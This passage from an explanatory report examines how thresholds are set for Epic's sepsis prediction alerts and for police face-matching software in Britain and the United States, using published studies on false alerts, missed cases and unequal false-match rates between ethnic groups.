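An Epic report predicted a PPV of 16% at a threshold of 4 and 50% at a threshold of 40, and a tool let hospital staff try other thresholds. These predictions were based on Epic's data, and the hospital had only begun to collect its own results.

### Version 1 at a threshold of 6

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis developed in 2,552 stays (7%). At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%), of which 843 involved sepsis, a positive predictive value (PPV) of 12%. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, 67% of the total. It also flagged 17% of the stays without sepsis, so a patient with sepsis was only about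 twice as likely to set off an alert as a patient without it.

Many of the correct alerts could have added little, because doctors treated most of these patients in time anyway. Only 183 of the 843 patients whom the model correctly flagged did not receive timely antibiotics, which is one for every 38 stays that it flagged. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that 60% of the patients whom the model missed received antibiotics in time, which leaves about 680 who did not. On these figures, the model flagged roughly one in five of the patients who did not receive antibiotics in time.

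The model's AUC was 0.63. MedCity News' *Popular sepsis prediction model works ‘substantially worse’ than claimed, researchers find* (2021) incorrectly reported this as the percentage of patients classified correctly, an easy mistake for a reader without statistical training. At a threshold of 6, the model classified about 80% of hospital stays correctly, fewer than the 93% it would have classified correctly by never issuing an alert.

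The same article quotes Anand Habib, a doctor who had seen the alerts in use. One of his patients had a lung disease that made him breathless and raised his heart rate, and the software warned of possible sepsis two or three times a day. Habib thought the repeated warnings distressed the nurses, who wondered each time whether they were failing the patient.

Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 in its own documents. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh traced the gap to Epic's definition of sepsis. The company identified cases from billing codes and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. It therefore built a model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. Singh considered this definition of little use to hospitals or patients, though he did not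 think Epic's analysis was wrong.

Version 1 also used antibiotics as an input, so a score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. In a later analysis that counted only the scores from before treatment began, the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, which is no better than guessing (cited in Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*).

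### Epic's reply

In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich reports Epic's objection that the Michigan researchers had used a hypothetical set-up and left out the tuning a hospital must do before turning the alerts on. Epic considered a threshold of 6 low, suited to a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients. It said doctors and ward nurses should have a higher threshold, with fewer false alerts. Epic added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

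It is sensible to consider different users, since a team whose whole job is to check on deteriorating patients can handle more false alerts than a nurse who is giving out medicines. But a threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range, and Michigan was using it for its own inpatients. The model already missed two-thirds of the cases at 6, and a higher threshold would have made this larger problem worse. The trade publication EHRIntelligence describes a test of version 1 at five other hospitals with thresholds of 8 to 10. The model raised fewer false alerts than older checklists, but it missed more cases and gave its warnings later.

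In Epic's own analysis, its model flagged 27% fewer patients than SIRS, a common set of sepsis criteria, and was more sensitive, according to the company's director of nursing in Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*. A hospital that already used SIRS might have gained something by switching to Epic's model even if most of the new alerts were false.

### The same threshold in Houston

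Harris Health, which runs two public hospitals in Houston, introduced version 1 of the Epic sepsis model in December 2022 and set the threshold at 6, as Epic recommended. The alert interrupted doctors and nurses when they opened the record of a patient who had reached that score. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 emergency visits from 2023. It counted the results first for sepsis within six hours of an alert, and then for sepsis at any time during the visit or the hospital stay that followed.

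| Threshold of 6 | Michigan, whole stay | Houston, within 6 hours | Houston, whole stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays or visits | 38,455 | 145,885 | 145,885 |
| Flagged | 6,971 (18%) | 7,183 (4.9%) | 7,183 (4.9%) |
| Flagged with sepsis | 843 | 550 | 2,253 |
| Sensitivity | 33% | 14.7% | 41.5% |
| PPV | 12% | 7.6% | 31.4% |

The same threshold flagged nearly one in five hospital stays in Michigan and one in 20 emergency department visits in Houston. The rates differ partly because the Michigan study covered people ill enough to be admitted, while most people who visit an emergency department go home.

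The whole-stay results for Houston look much better than the six-hour results, but they include alerts that arrived after sepsis had begun. About half of the alerts for patients with sepsis were late, and the median warning time was zero minutes. The paper also gives two different counts of alerts in the six hours before sepsis, 550 in its main table and 1,126 in its analysis of timing. If the larger number is right, the six-hour PPV was about 16% and the sensitivity about 26%, so the alerts still missed most cases.

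Results also varied between hospitals in other studies. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined three studies of version 1 and found an average AUC of 0.65. The figures for individual hospitals ran from 0.54 to 0.72, all below the range Epic had reported.

### Version 2 in four health systems

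For version 2, Epic changed the statistical method and let hospitals retrain the model on their own past patients. It also replaced the billing codes with Sepsis-3, an international definition based on suspected infection and failing organs. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, in Becker's Hospital Review, quotes the company as saying that Sepsis-3 did not exist when Epic developed the first model.

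Many hospitals have been slow to switch to version 2 of Epic's sepsis model. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 organisations were still using version 1, according to Epic figures published in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

The 2026 study covers 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays in four health systems: the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University, Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and MetroHealth in Cleveland. Each had retrained the model on its own patients. To compare the systems fairly, the researchers found the score at which each system's model caught 60% of sepsis cases. The table shows these scores and their consequences. The number flagged per 10,000 is a rough calculation from the published rates.

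| At 60% sensitivity | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Base rate of sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| False-positive rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Flagged per 10,000 visits or stays | 1,900 | 1,500 | 800 | 500 |
| Alerts to check per case of sepsis within 4 hours | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |
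| Alerts to check per case within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Alerts to check per case later in the stay | 8 | 4 | 7 | 4 |

Version 2 was better than version 1 in all four systems, giving fewer false alerts without missing more cases. When both versions were set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, the share of alerts that were correct (the PPV) was 7% to 14% for version 1 and 13% to 26% for version 2.

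The number of alerts staff must check per case depends heavily on how soon after an alert sepsis must begin for the case to count. In Michigan, staff would check 69 alerts for each case that began within four hours but only eight for each that began later in the stay. An alert three days early may be useful if the hospital adds the patient to a watch list, but it is of little use to a nurse who must decide whether to call a doctor now.

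### Why hospitals cannot share a threshold

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Epic recommended a threshold of 25 for a hospital's first evaluation of version 2. If all four health systems had used 25, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. The other three would have caught more than 60%, but with more alerts than the table shows. Nobody could have predicted from the threshold alone which health system would have which problem.

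One reason is that scores from version 2 are not calibrated. Dutta and colleagues point out that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis. Retraining also changes the model, so a score of 14 may not mean the same risk in Michigan as in Cleveland.

The patients differ as well. Sepsis that develops in hospital is more complex and harder to predict than sepsis that patients arrive with. At Emory, 72% of cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% in Michigan. The Michigan and Oregon data came only from large specialist hospitals, where patients stayed longer and had more complicated illnesses. An earlier study of nine hospitals, which the University of Michigan summarises in *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found the same pattern with version 1, which performed worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

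The speed of a hospital's blood tests also affects the results. During a patient's first hour, version 2 does not produce reliable scores until a blood count is available. The researchers therefore left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. In Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. If they are counted as missed, the Michigan threshold caught about 42% of cases instead of 60%. A hospital that runs blood tests faster would have fewer such cases, with no change to the model or the threshold.

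A single threshold may not suit even one organisation. Dutta and colleagues studied version 2 at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the northeastern United States. The threshold that best balanced sensitivity against false alerts was 9 across all patients, but 18 for patients admitted through the emergency department. At a threshold of 18, the model would still have flagged 36% of these admissions, because these patients were much more likely to have sepsis than the average visitor.

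The right threshold can also change quickly. In April 2020, a few weeks after the University of Michigan's first COVID-19 patient arrived, nurses complained of too many sepsis alerts and the hospital paused them, EHRIntelligence reported. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compares the number of alerts before and during the pandemic. According to the university's account of the study, alerts spiked even though hospitals had cancelled operations and had fewer patients. The model and the threshold were the same, but the patients were sicker.

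### Counting patients and counting alerts

In a preprint, Tuttle and colleagues analysed 31,951 hospital visits and stays at three hospitals near Boston in 2024. They used the standard version 2 model, without retraining, at a threshold of 25. Of the patients flagged, 14.5% had sepsis, but only 4% of the alerts were right. A hospital that reads only the first figure may therefore expect its alerts to be right more often than they are.

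The first figure counts each patient once, however many times their score crossed the threshold. For patients who developed sepsis, the researchers took the highest score in the eight hours before it began. For everyone else, they took the highest score of the whole stay. A patient counted as flagged if that score was 25 or more. The model flagged 62% of the patients who developed sepsis, with about six false flags for every correct one.

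The second figure is based on individual predictions. The researchers went through each stay hour by hour, starting two hours after admission. At each step they took the highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight, so a patient who stayed for three days contributed dozens of predictions. Counted this way, there were about 24 false alerts for every correct one.

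Suppose ten patients each set off five alerts, and two of the patients develop sepsis. For each of those two, only the last two alerts come within eight hours of onset. Two of the ten flagged patients had sepsis, so the positive predictive value (PPV) by patient is 20%. But only four of the 50 alerts gave a timely warning, so the PPV by alert is 8%, which is the rate that the nurses answering the alerts will see.

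Counting by patient can also make a model look better at ranking. The AUC at the Boston hospitals was 0.86 by patient and 0.62 by prediction. Counting by patient leaves out false alerts for people who develop sepsis much later. The short stays of patients without sepsis also raise the AUC by patient. Half of them left within five hours, so they had little time to set off a false alert, while half of the patients with sepsis stayed for about a week or more.

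The gap between per-patient and per-prediction results was smaller at Mass General Brigham, where the AUC was 0.89 by patient and 0.84 by prediction when sepsis had to follow within eight hours. That group had retrained the model, and the two teams calculated the figures differently. Mass General Brigham's result is an average of separate hourly comparisons, so the model's score did not benefit from most sepsis beginning soon after arrival. A hospital should therefore not assume that its own results would drop as sharply, but it should ask whether a quoted PPV was calculated by patient or by prediction.

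A hospital should count patients if an alert puts the patient on a list that a specialist nurse reviews once, and count alerts if every new alert interrupts somebody.

### The alert that muting hides

Hospitals often mute an alert for several hours after it first appears so that staff do not have to answer the same warning every 15 minutes. In the 2026 study of four health systems, Wong and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute and found that it greatly reduced the number of alerts. The PPV stayed low, however, because muting does not make the first alert more accurate.

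When Tuttle and colleagues tested the same eight-hour muting period on the Boston data, the AUC by prediction fell from 0.62 to 0.53, which is close to guessing. They suspect that early false alerts were common among patients who later developed sepsis, and that muting hid later alerts that would have been useful.

For example, a patient might arrive breathless, with a score that crosses the threshold at 9 a.m. A nurse finds no sign of infection and dismisses the alert, which mutes further alerts until 5 p.m. At 1 p.m. the patient develops a fever and the score rises again, but the staff see no warning. Sepsis begins at 4 p.m. A count by patient would record this as a success because the score was above the threshold in the eight hours before sepsis, even though the staff received only the false alert.

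A shorter mute would have let the second warning through, but it would also have produced more repeated alerts for other patients. To choose a muting period, a hospital can replay its stored scores with different periods and count how many sepsis cases would have had their only timely alert muted. An eight-hour mute may be safe on one ward but dangerous on another.

### A hospital that set its goals first

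Intermountain Medical Center in Utah built its own sepsis model before Epic's existed. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* (Brown, Jones and colleagues, 2016) describes two earlier attempts that went badly. The hospital group had overestimated how well one alerting tool performed, and a separate warning system for triage nurses at first produced so many false alerts that clinicians stopped engaging with it.

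This time, the clinicians said in advance that the model had to find 80% of patients with severe sepsis and raise fewer than 15 false alerts a day. A doctor can judge whether those numbers are tolerable without knowing what an AUC is. The team then examined the model's results on past patients, including individual cases, and chose a threshold of 0.05. They knew the score was not a reliable probability, so they did not read this as a 5% risk.

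The software checked each patient once, an hour after arrival, and sent any alert to the nurse in charge of the emergency department. Over 15 months and 93,773 visits, it caught 76.4% of the 352 severe cases, slightly below the goal. It typically sent about ten false alerts a day, well within the limit. The team had chosen a cautious threshold to avoid driving clinicians away again.

A threshold of 0.036 would have met both goals, with a sensitivity of 80.1% and about 12 false alerts a day. It would have caught roughly 13 more cases over the 15 months, with about 80 extra false alerts for each additional case. The team could know this only afterwards, but because it had written the goals down, it could see which way to move the threshold and how far it could go.

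Only 5.8% of the alerts were correct, a lower positive predictive value (PPV) than at any of the four health systems that tested version 2. This is partly because the team counted only severe cases that needed intensive care, which made up fewer than one in 250 visits. But a single nurse received the alerts, and the department had agreed to the number of alerts. A low PPV is easier to tolerate when a whole department gets ten false alerts a day than when every nurse gets several.

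Clinicians also distrusted alerts that came before any laboratory results, so the team moved the check from 60 to 90 minutes after arrival. Brown and colleagues report that the change hardly improved the model's accuracy but substantially improved trust. They do not report how many alerts led to earlier treatment.

### What a silent trial requires

In a silent trial, the software calculates scores for real patients but does not show them to the people providing care. The hospital later compares the scores with what happened to the patients. Mass General Brigham did this with version 2 from March to August 2024, before deciding whether to use it, and collected results for 198,494 visits and stays.

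Alerts change the data that a hospital would use to judge them. Researchers applying the Sepsis-3 definition to electronic records usually count a patient as having a suspected infection when staff order a culture and antibiotics. If a nurse sees an alert and a doctor responds by ordering both, the alert can help create a sepsis case that then counts as a correct prediction. The study of four health systems began after the alerts were live, and Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the model appear more accurate. They could not turn the alerts off to test this because the hospitals already relied on them.

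A hospital without statisticians can do most of the work with a spreadsheet, but it needs its software staff to run the model in silent mode and export every score with the time and the ward. It also needs its doctors to decide which patients had sepsis and when it began. This is harder than the arithmetic, and the hospital must choose a definition of sepsis before it can calculate how often its alerts are right. In the trial at Mass General Brigham, 5,832 stays met the Sepsis-3 definition, but only 2,366 met a definition based on the federal standard for hospital quality reports. The PPV was 11.4% with the first definition and 6.8% with the second.

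Automatic definitions are also sometimes wrong, so somebody should read a sample of records, including some from patients the model did not flag. Mass General Brigham's researchers checked 35 records to confirm that their database searches worked. Intermountain used trained reviewers to confirm its severe cases.

For each threshold under consideration, the hospital should then count:

- the alerts per day on each ward, with and without muting
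- the share of alerts that sepsis followed within the time in which staff could act
- the sepsis cases without any alert
- the cases in which a doctor had already ordered antibiotics before the alert

The last count shows how many correct alerts would have told staff something new.

The trial must run long enough to include a useful number of sepsis cases. A hospital with 2,000 visits a month and sepsis in 3% of them would see about 240 cases in four months. If the model caught 60% of these, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 54% to 66%. A single month would be misleading. Intermountain had about 23 severe cases a month, and its monthly sensitivity ranged from 64% to 89% at the same threshold. The hospital should choose a threshold from the first months, check it on the last, and repeat this when it retrains the model or its patients change.

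Software can suggest a threshold from the same data, but the hospital still has to decide whether to accept it. The balanced threshold of 9 at Mass General Brigham came from a standard formula that gives equal weight to sensitivity and the false-positive rate. With sepsis in 2.9% of stays, the formula treats one missed case as being as bad as about 33 false alerts. The threshold would have flagged 21% of all patients, and staff would have checked almost nine patients for each one with sepsis. A hospital with a dedicated response team might accept that workload more readily than one with few nurses.

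The results may also give the hospital a reason to leave the alerts off. At Mass General Brigham, no threshold produced a PPV above 50%, even very high ones that few patients reached. Dutta and colleagues found only one study that suggested an Epic sepsis model had improved patients' outcomes, and they considered it prone to bias because it relied on billing codes and compared patients from before and after the hospital introduced the alerts. A hospital should therefore decide before the trial how many alerts its staff can answer and how many cases the model must catch, and agree not to switch the alerts on if no threshold meets both limits.

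## Face-matching thresholds in police work

Police forces use face-matching software to identify people in photographs, such as stills from a shop's security camera. The software compares the photograph with a database of known faces, often of people the police have arrested, and shows an officer those that score above a similarity threshold. A low threshold gives officers more wrong people to look at, but raising it too far can exclude the right person. A false match can send police to an innocent person's home, whereas a false sepsis alert mostly wastes a nurse's time.

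### How a face search works

The software turns each face into a list of numbers. It compares the list for the searched photograph with the list for each photograph in the database and gives each pair a similarity score. Then it returns the highest-scoring faces, which the police call candidates.

*Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, describes a test of the Cognitec software that British police use to search the Police National Database. Two settings control the list of candidates an officer sees. One is the maximum number of candidates, which the laboratory took to be 200. The other is the threshold, the lowest score at which a face can appear.

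With good photographs and no threshold, the software put the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches for people in the test database. The threshold matters when the person is not in the database, because without one the software still returns the closest faces it has, and all of them are wrong.

Sensitivity here is the share of searches for people who are in the database that return the right person. The false-positive rate is the share of searches for people who are not in it that return anyone.

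### Why a score of 0.8 is not an 80% chance

A similarity score measures how alike two photographs are on a scale the manufacturer chose. Cognitec's scores can be mistaken for probabilities because the thresholds in the test ran from 0.70 to 0.90. The software Britain has bought to replace Cognitec's uses thresholds in the thousands.

The chance that a candidate is the right person also depends on the base rate, which here is the share of searches that are for people in the database. At a threshold of 0.80, the test found a sensitivity of 99.0% and a false-positive rate of 2.7%. With these error rates, the right person appears in 97% of the searches that return a result if half of all searches are for people in the database, but in only 43% if the share is 2%.

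The size of the database matters too. If two different people have a small chance *q* of scoring above the threshold, and the database holds *N* photographs, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*

Suppose *q*, the chance that the software wrongly matches photographs of two different people, is one in ten million. A search of 180,000 photographs then has a 1.8% chance of a false match, while a search of 19 million has an 85% chance and returns about two wrong faces on average. The software is just as accurate in each comparison, but the larger search makes about 100 times as many comparisons, and each one is another chance of a false match.

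A threshold that produces few false matches in a test may produce many in a larger database. The Police National Database is 100 times as large as the laboratory's test database. If every comparison carried the same risk of a false match, the false-positive rate of 2.7% at a threshold of 0.80 would rise to about 94% in the national database. The real increase should be smaller, because false matches are concentrated among certain faces. Calculating the rate separately for each of the test's six groups, defined by ethnicity and sex, gives an average of about 57%. Both figures are rough, since the national database has a different mix of people from the test database.

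### The dispute over Amazon Rekognition

In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Rekognition, a face-matching service that Amazon sold to police forces and other customers. The ACLU put 25,000 arrest photographs in a database and searched it for all 535 members of Congress at the default threshold of 80% similarity. The service matched 28 members with photographs of other people. Nearly 40% of the 28 were people of colour, who made up about 20% of Congress.

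Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the wrong threshold. It considered 80% suitable for tasks such as recognising celebrities in photographs. It first said it advised at least 95% for police work, and within days it recommended 99%. Amazon also searched for members of Congress in a database of more than 850,000 faces, using a 99% threshold, and reported no false matches.

A similarity score of 80% does not mean an 80% chance of a match. If it did, at least four in five of the ACLU's matches should have been right, but all 28 were wrong because the people it searched for were not in its database. The test measured a false-positive rate of about 5% per search. It could not show how often a match would be right for a police force, which holds photographs of some of the people it searches for. The 28 errors came from more than 13 million comparisons, so even at the default threshold, fewer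 than one comparison in 400,000 produced a false match.

Amazon's search supports its claim that a higher threshold removes most false matches. But a police force that raises its threshold also needs to know how many true matches it will lose with security camera photographs, and a search that returns no false matches doesn't measure that.

The ACLU was concerned with how police would use Rekognition, which had a default threshold of 80%. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, the best-known police user of Rekognition, said in early 2019 that it neither set nor used a threshold. Its investigators received the five closest faces for every search, however low the scores. A search for someone who wasn't in the database therefore always returned five wrong people, and the office relied on its investigators to reject them. Amazon's recommended threshold of 99% had no effect on these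 searches. Amazon suspended police use of the service in 2020 and extended the suspension indefinitely in 2021.

### Unequal false matches in the British test

The Police National Database combines records from every police force in Britain. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), officers can search about 19 million custody photographs and run around 25,000 face searches a month. The current version of Cognitec's software arrived in 2021.

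The National Physical Laboratory tested it with photographs of 401 people, mostly actors and extras but also some police cadets. The laboratory placed some of these photographs among about 180,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. The first five columns of the table give the false-positive rate at each threshold, and the last gives the sensitivity at the highest threshold.

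| Person in the searched photograph | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | Sensitivity at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 71.6% | 38.5% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 0% | 90.1% |
| Asian women | 48.0% | 20.9% | 3.0% | 0% | 0% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 38.6% | 15.8% | 5.3% | 0.4% | 0% | 99.0% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 6.2% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% | 83.0% |
| White women | 14.9% | 3.2% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 92.1% |
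| White men | 8.4% | 1.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90.5% |
| Everyone | 32.6% | 13.1% | 2.7% | 0.2% | 0% | 91.9% |

At 0.80, a search for a Black woman who was not in the database returned somebody about 100 times as often as a search for a white woman. That ratio is imprecise because the test included only 60 Black women and produced hardly any false positives for white women. Given the laboratory's margin of error, the true false-positive rate for Black women could be from about 5% to 15%, but even 5% is far above the rate for white women. The rate at this threshold also varied by age, from 5.2% for people in their twenties to 0.1% for people over 41.

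At a threshold of 0.70, the false match rate for Black women is about five times the rate for white women, a smaller ratio than at 0.80. But seven in ten searches for Black women who aren't in the database return a wrong person, compared with one in ten at 0.80. Raising the threshold reduces false matches for every group but increases the ratio between them, so someone who looked only at the ratio could choose the threshold that harms the most people.

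At 0.90, the software made no false matches, but it missed 17% of the Black men who were in the database and 1% of the Asian men. At 0.85, it missed less than 5% of each of the six groups, and the differences in false matches between groups were too small for the laboratory to rule out chance. If the police had only 180,000 photographs, and all their searches used pictures as good as those in the test, 0.85 would be an attractive choice.

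In theory, the police could use a different threshold for each group. To keep false matches near 1% in this test, they would need about 0.85 for Black women and between 0.75 and 0.80 for white women. But an officer would have to decide the ethnicity and sex of an unidentified person before each search, often from a poor photograph, and could apply the wrong threshold by mistake.

False matches harm people whose photographs are in the database, because they can become suspects. Most wrong candidates belong to the same group as the person in the searched photograph, so a search for one Black woman mainly puts other Black women at risk. The laboratory also calculated that, if the searched photographs had the same mix of people as arrests in England and Wales, 13% of searches for people outside the database would return a false match at a threshold of 0.70. Black women account for about 1% of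 those arrests but would make up 9% of the top-ranked false matches. White men account for 69% of the arrests and would make up 29%.

### The threshold that went up and came down

The laboratory gave the Home Office its draft findings in March 2024, according to *Police*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Jones, 2026). Police chiefs learned of them in September, as Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold that would greatly reduce the bias. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the council reversed the change the following month.

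Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* reports that an official inspection dates both decisions to November 2024. On either account, the higher threshold did not last long. The public learned about the bias in December 2025, when the Home Office published the test. The ICO, Britain's data-protection regulator, had heard of it only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

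The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police were using. However, the Home Office reported in its summary that, at the setting used by police, the software found the right person in over 99% of searches for people in the database. In the laboratory's test, sensitivity was 97.4% at a threshold of 0.85 and 99.0% at 0.80. If the Home Office's figure comes from that test, the police were using a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the false-positive rates differed widely between groups.

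The forces had a reasonable argument. A search may be the only way to identify a violent offender, and an officer can dismiss a wrong face in minutes, while missing the right one may leave a crime unsolved. The laboratory's photographs were also much better than many that the police have, since most showed a whole face, in focus and looking at the camera. A person seen from above on a dim security camera will score lower against their own custody photograph, so a threshold of 0.90 could miss far more than the 8% it missed in the test. The laboratory notes that the threshold may need adjusting for photograph quality.

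But the fall from 56% to 14% is in the share of searches that returned a list of candidates, and many of those lists may not have included the right person. Out of every 100 searches, 42 that used to return somebody now returned nobody. In the test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost seven of every 100 people who were in the database. If police photographs behaved the same way, no more than about seven of the 42 lost results could have included the right person, and the other 35 or so would have been false leads. With poorer photographs, more of the lost results would have included the right person. The inspection found that the change reduced both false and successful matches, but neither it nor the council's documents, as the press describes them, give separate figures for the two.

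This split matters because of the volume of searches. At 25,000 searches a month, the lower threshold produces about 14,000 results to review and the higher one 3,500. If one in 20 of the extra 10,500 results includes the right person, the forces would gain about 525 genuine leads a month, and officers would have to reject everybody on nearly 10,000 other lists. A detective might accept 19 wasted reviews for one good lead, as a safety officer might when checking factory parts. But the detective's reviews place people under suspicion, and those people have no say in the choice of threshold.

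To measure the split, the council could have collected several hundred old searches in which other evidence later identified the person. Rerunning them at each threshold would have shown how many real suspects a higher threshold loses and how many wrong people it removes from each group. These cases might be easier than average because the police had solved them, but they would have given the chiefs better evidence than the number of lists. Collecting them might have been difficult, since the inspectors found that forces often lacked the information to tell how much face searches helped their investigations.

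Without such figures, police chiefs had to weigh measured evidence of the bias against a fall in results. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of face recognition at London's Metropolitan Police, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. His argument does not settle whether the fall in results mostly inconvenienced the forces or mostly meant they missed real suspects.

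### What the officers who check matches can correct

The Home Office's main defence is that no one becomes a suspect from the software's result alone. A specially trained operator looks at the candidates, and if the operator confirms a match, an investigating officer reviews it. The result counts as intelligence, so the police must find other evidence before they act on it. The Home Office says these checks existed before the test and reduce the risk of investigating the wrong person.

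An operator can reject a candidate who has a different nose or a scar that the suspect lacks. An investigator can rule out a candidate who was in prison or abroad at the time. Both checks remove false matches that would otherwise reach the public, so a force with neither would need a much higher threshold.

However, the software has searched 19 million photographs for the faces most like the suspect's, so the wrong candidates are the people who are hardest to tell apart from the suspect. The laboratory's test happened to include a pair of identical twins, whose scores against each other were as high as those for two photographs of the same person. An operator comparing these candidates with a blurred still may sometimes face a choice almost as hard as telling the twins apart.

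An operator also cannot find a person whom the software left off the list. If the suspect has never been in custody, the right answer is that none of the candidates match, but an operator who is given a list may assume that the suspect could be on it. With a high enough threshold, the list would have been empty and the operator would have had no candidates to judge. The second officer sees a candidate whom a colleague has already confirmed, so the two checks are not fully independent. Everyone in the database has been in police custody at least once, so a wrong candidate may have a record that makes them look plausible.

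Review removes the inequality only if operators are better at rejecting wrong candidates from the groups that appear most often in false results. Suppose they reject nine in ten false results for every group. At the test's threshold of 0.80, the rate of false results would fall from 9.9% to about 1% for Black women and from 0.1% to 0.01% for white women. A search for a Black woman would still be about 100 times as likely to end in a mistake as a search for a white woman. The laboratory did not test the operators, so the Home Office cannot use the test to work out what share of wrong candidates they reject.

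His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS), which inspects police forces, examined the checks in 2026. It found that some less experienced investigators did not understand that they had to corroborate a match, according to its press release, *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports that inspectors also found a small number of cases in which officers relied too heavily on the software and took inappropriate action.

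A match does not meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification. In a Home Office survey of 779 users of the database, reported by Biometric Update, about a third got this wrong or were unsure. Nearly two-thirds could not remember any training on face recognition in the past year. Only 13% of eligible users took part, so the results may not represent the rest.

Few forces would notice if the checks were failing. They are supposed to audit 1% of their search records. According to the council's figures, reported by LBC, 12 of 43 forces had audited at least the required number, and 22 had sent in no return or an incomplete one. The others had no auditor or one who could not open the database.

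By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database. The inspectorate was asked to look for them but could not establish with certainty whether the bias had contributed to any. This is little reassurance, because so many forces keep poor records. Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against surveillance, lists earlier wrongful arrests involving face recognition, including that of a man whom police held for nine hours. Arrests are also only the most visible harm, and nobody knows how many people the police have questioned because of a false match. When a member of Parliament asked for an estimate of misidentifications, Jones did not give one.

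### Live cameras and the threshold of 0.64

Police also use live face recognition, in which cameras scan people as they walk past and software compares them with a watchlist. The software, NeoFace, is made by NEC rather than Cognitec, so its threshold of 0.6 cannot be compared with Cognitec's 0.80. A watchlist may hold 10,000 photographs instead of 19 million, but the software checks everybody who passes, and almost none of them are wanted.

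The National Physical Laboratory tested NeoFace before it tested Cognitec. ID Tech Wire reports that at a threshold of 0.60, the chance of a false match was one in 6,000. There was one false match at 0.62 and none at 0.64. At 0.58 and below, Black people were significantly more likely to be falsely matched than Asian or white people. A small change in the threshold therefore determined whether the test detected a bias.

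Results on the street look better. According to POST, the research office of the British Parliament, 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were correct, a positive predictive value of 99.5%. The other ten were false alerts, about one in every 330,000 scans (0.0003%). At the rate in the laboratory's test, there would have been more than 500.

POST says that these results came from a threshold of 0.6. But Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* reports that the laboratory recommends 0.64 and that the Home Office has adopted it. A higher threshold or a shorter watchlist would explain some of the difference from the test. Either way, the alerts cannot show how many wanted people walked past the cameras unnoticed.

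Human review also works differently on the street, because the person is present and can prove who they are. The police can therefore correct a mistake quickly, but the correction is still a burden on the person. Shaun Thompson, a campaigner against knife crime, is suing the Metropolitan Police after its cameras misidentified him. He says officers detained him for 30 minutes while he proved his identity. In a search of the national database, someone wrongly matched may not know that anybody has looked at their photograph until an officer visits.

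The Home Office has not set a maximum share of misidentifications for live facial recognition, as Jones stated in another answer headed *Police* (2026), and forces can lower the threshold without asking a judge. Some forces have chosen to be cautious. Essex Police, for example, paused its live cameras after finding possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

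### New software and the power to change the setting

The Home Office has bought software from another company, Idemia, for a new national system. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), the software found everyone who was in the database and returned nobody for people who were not, at every threshold between 3,052 and 3,981. On the same photographs, Cognitec's software had either missed people or returned the wrong people at every threshold in the table.

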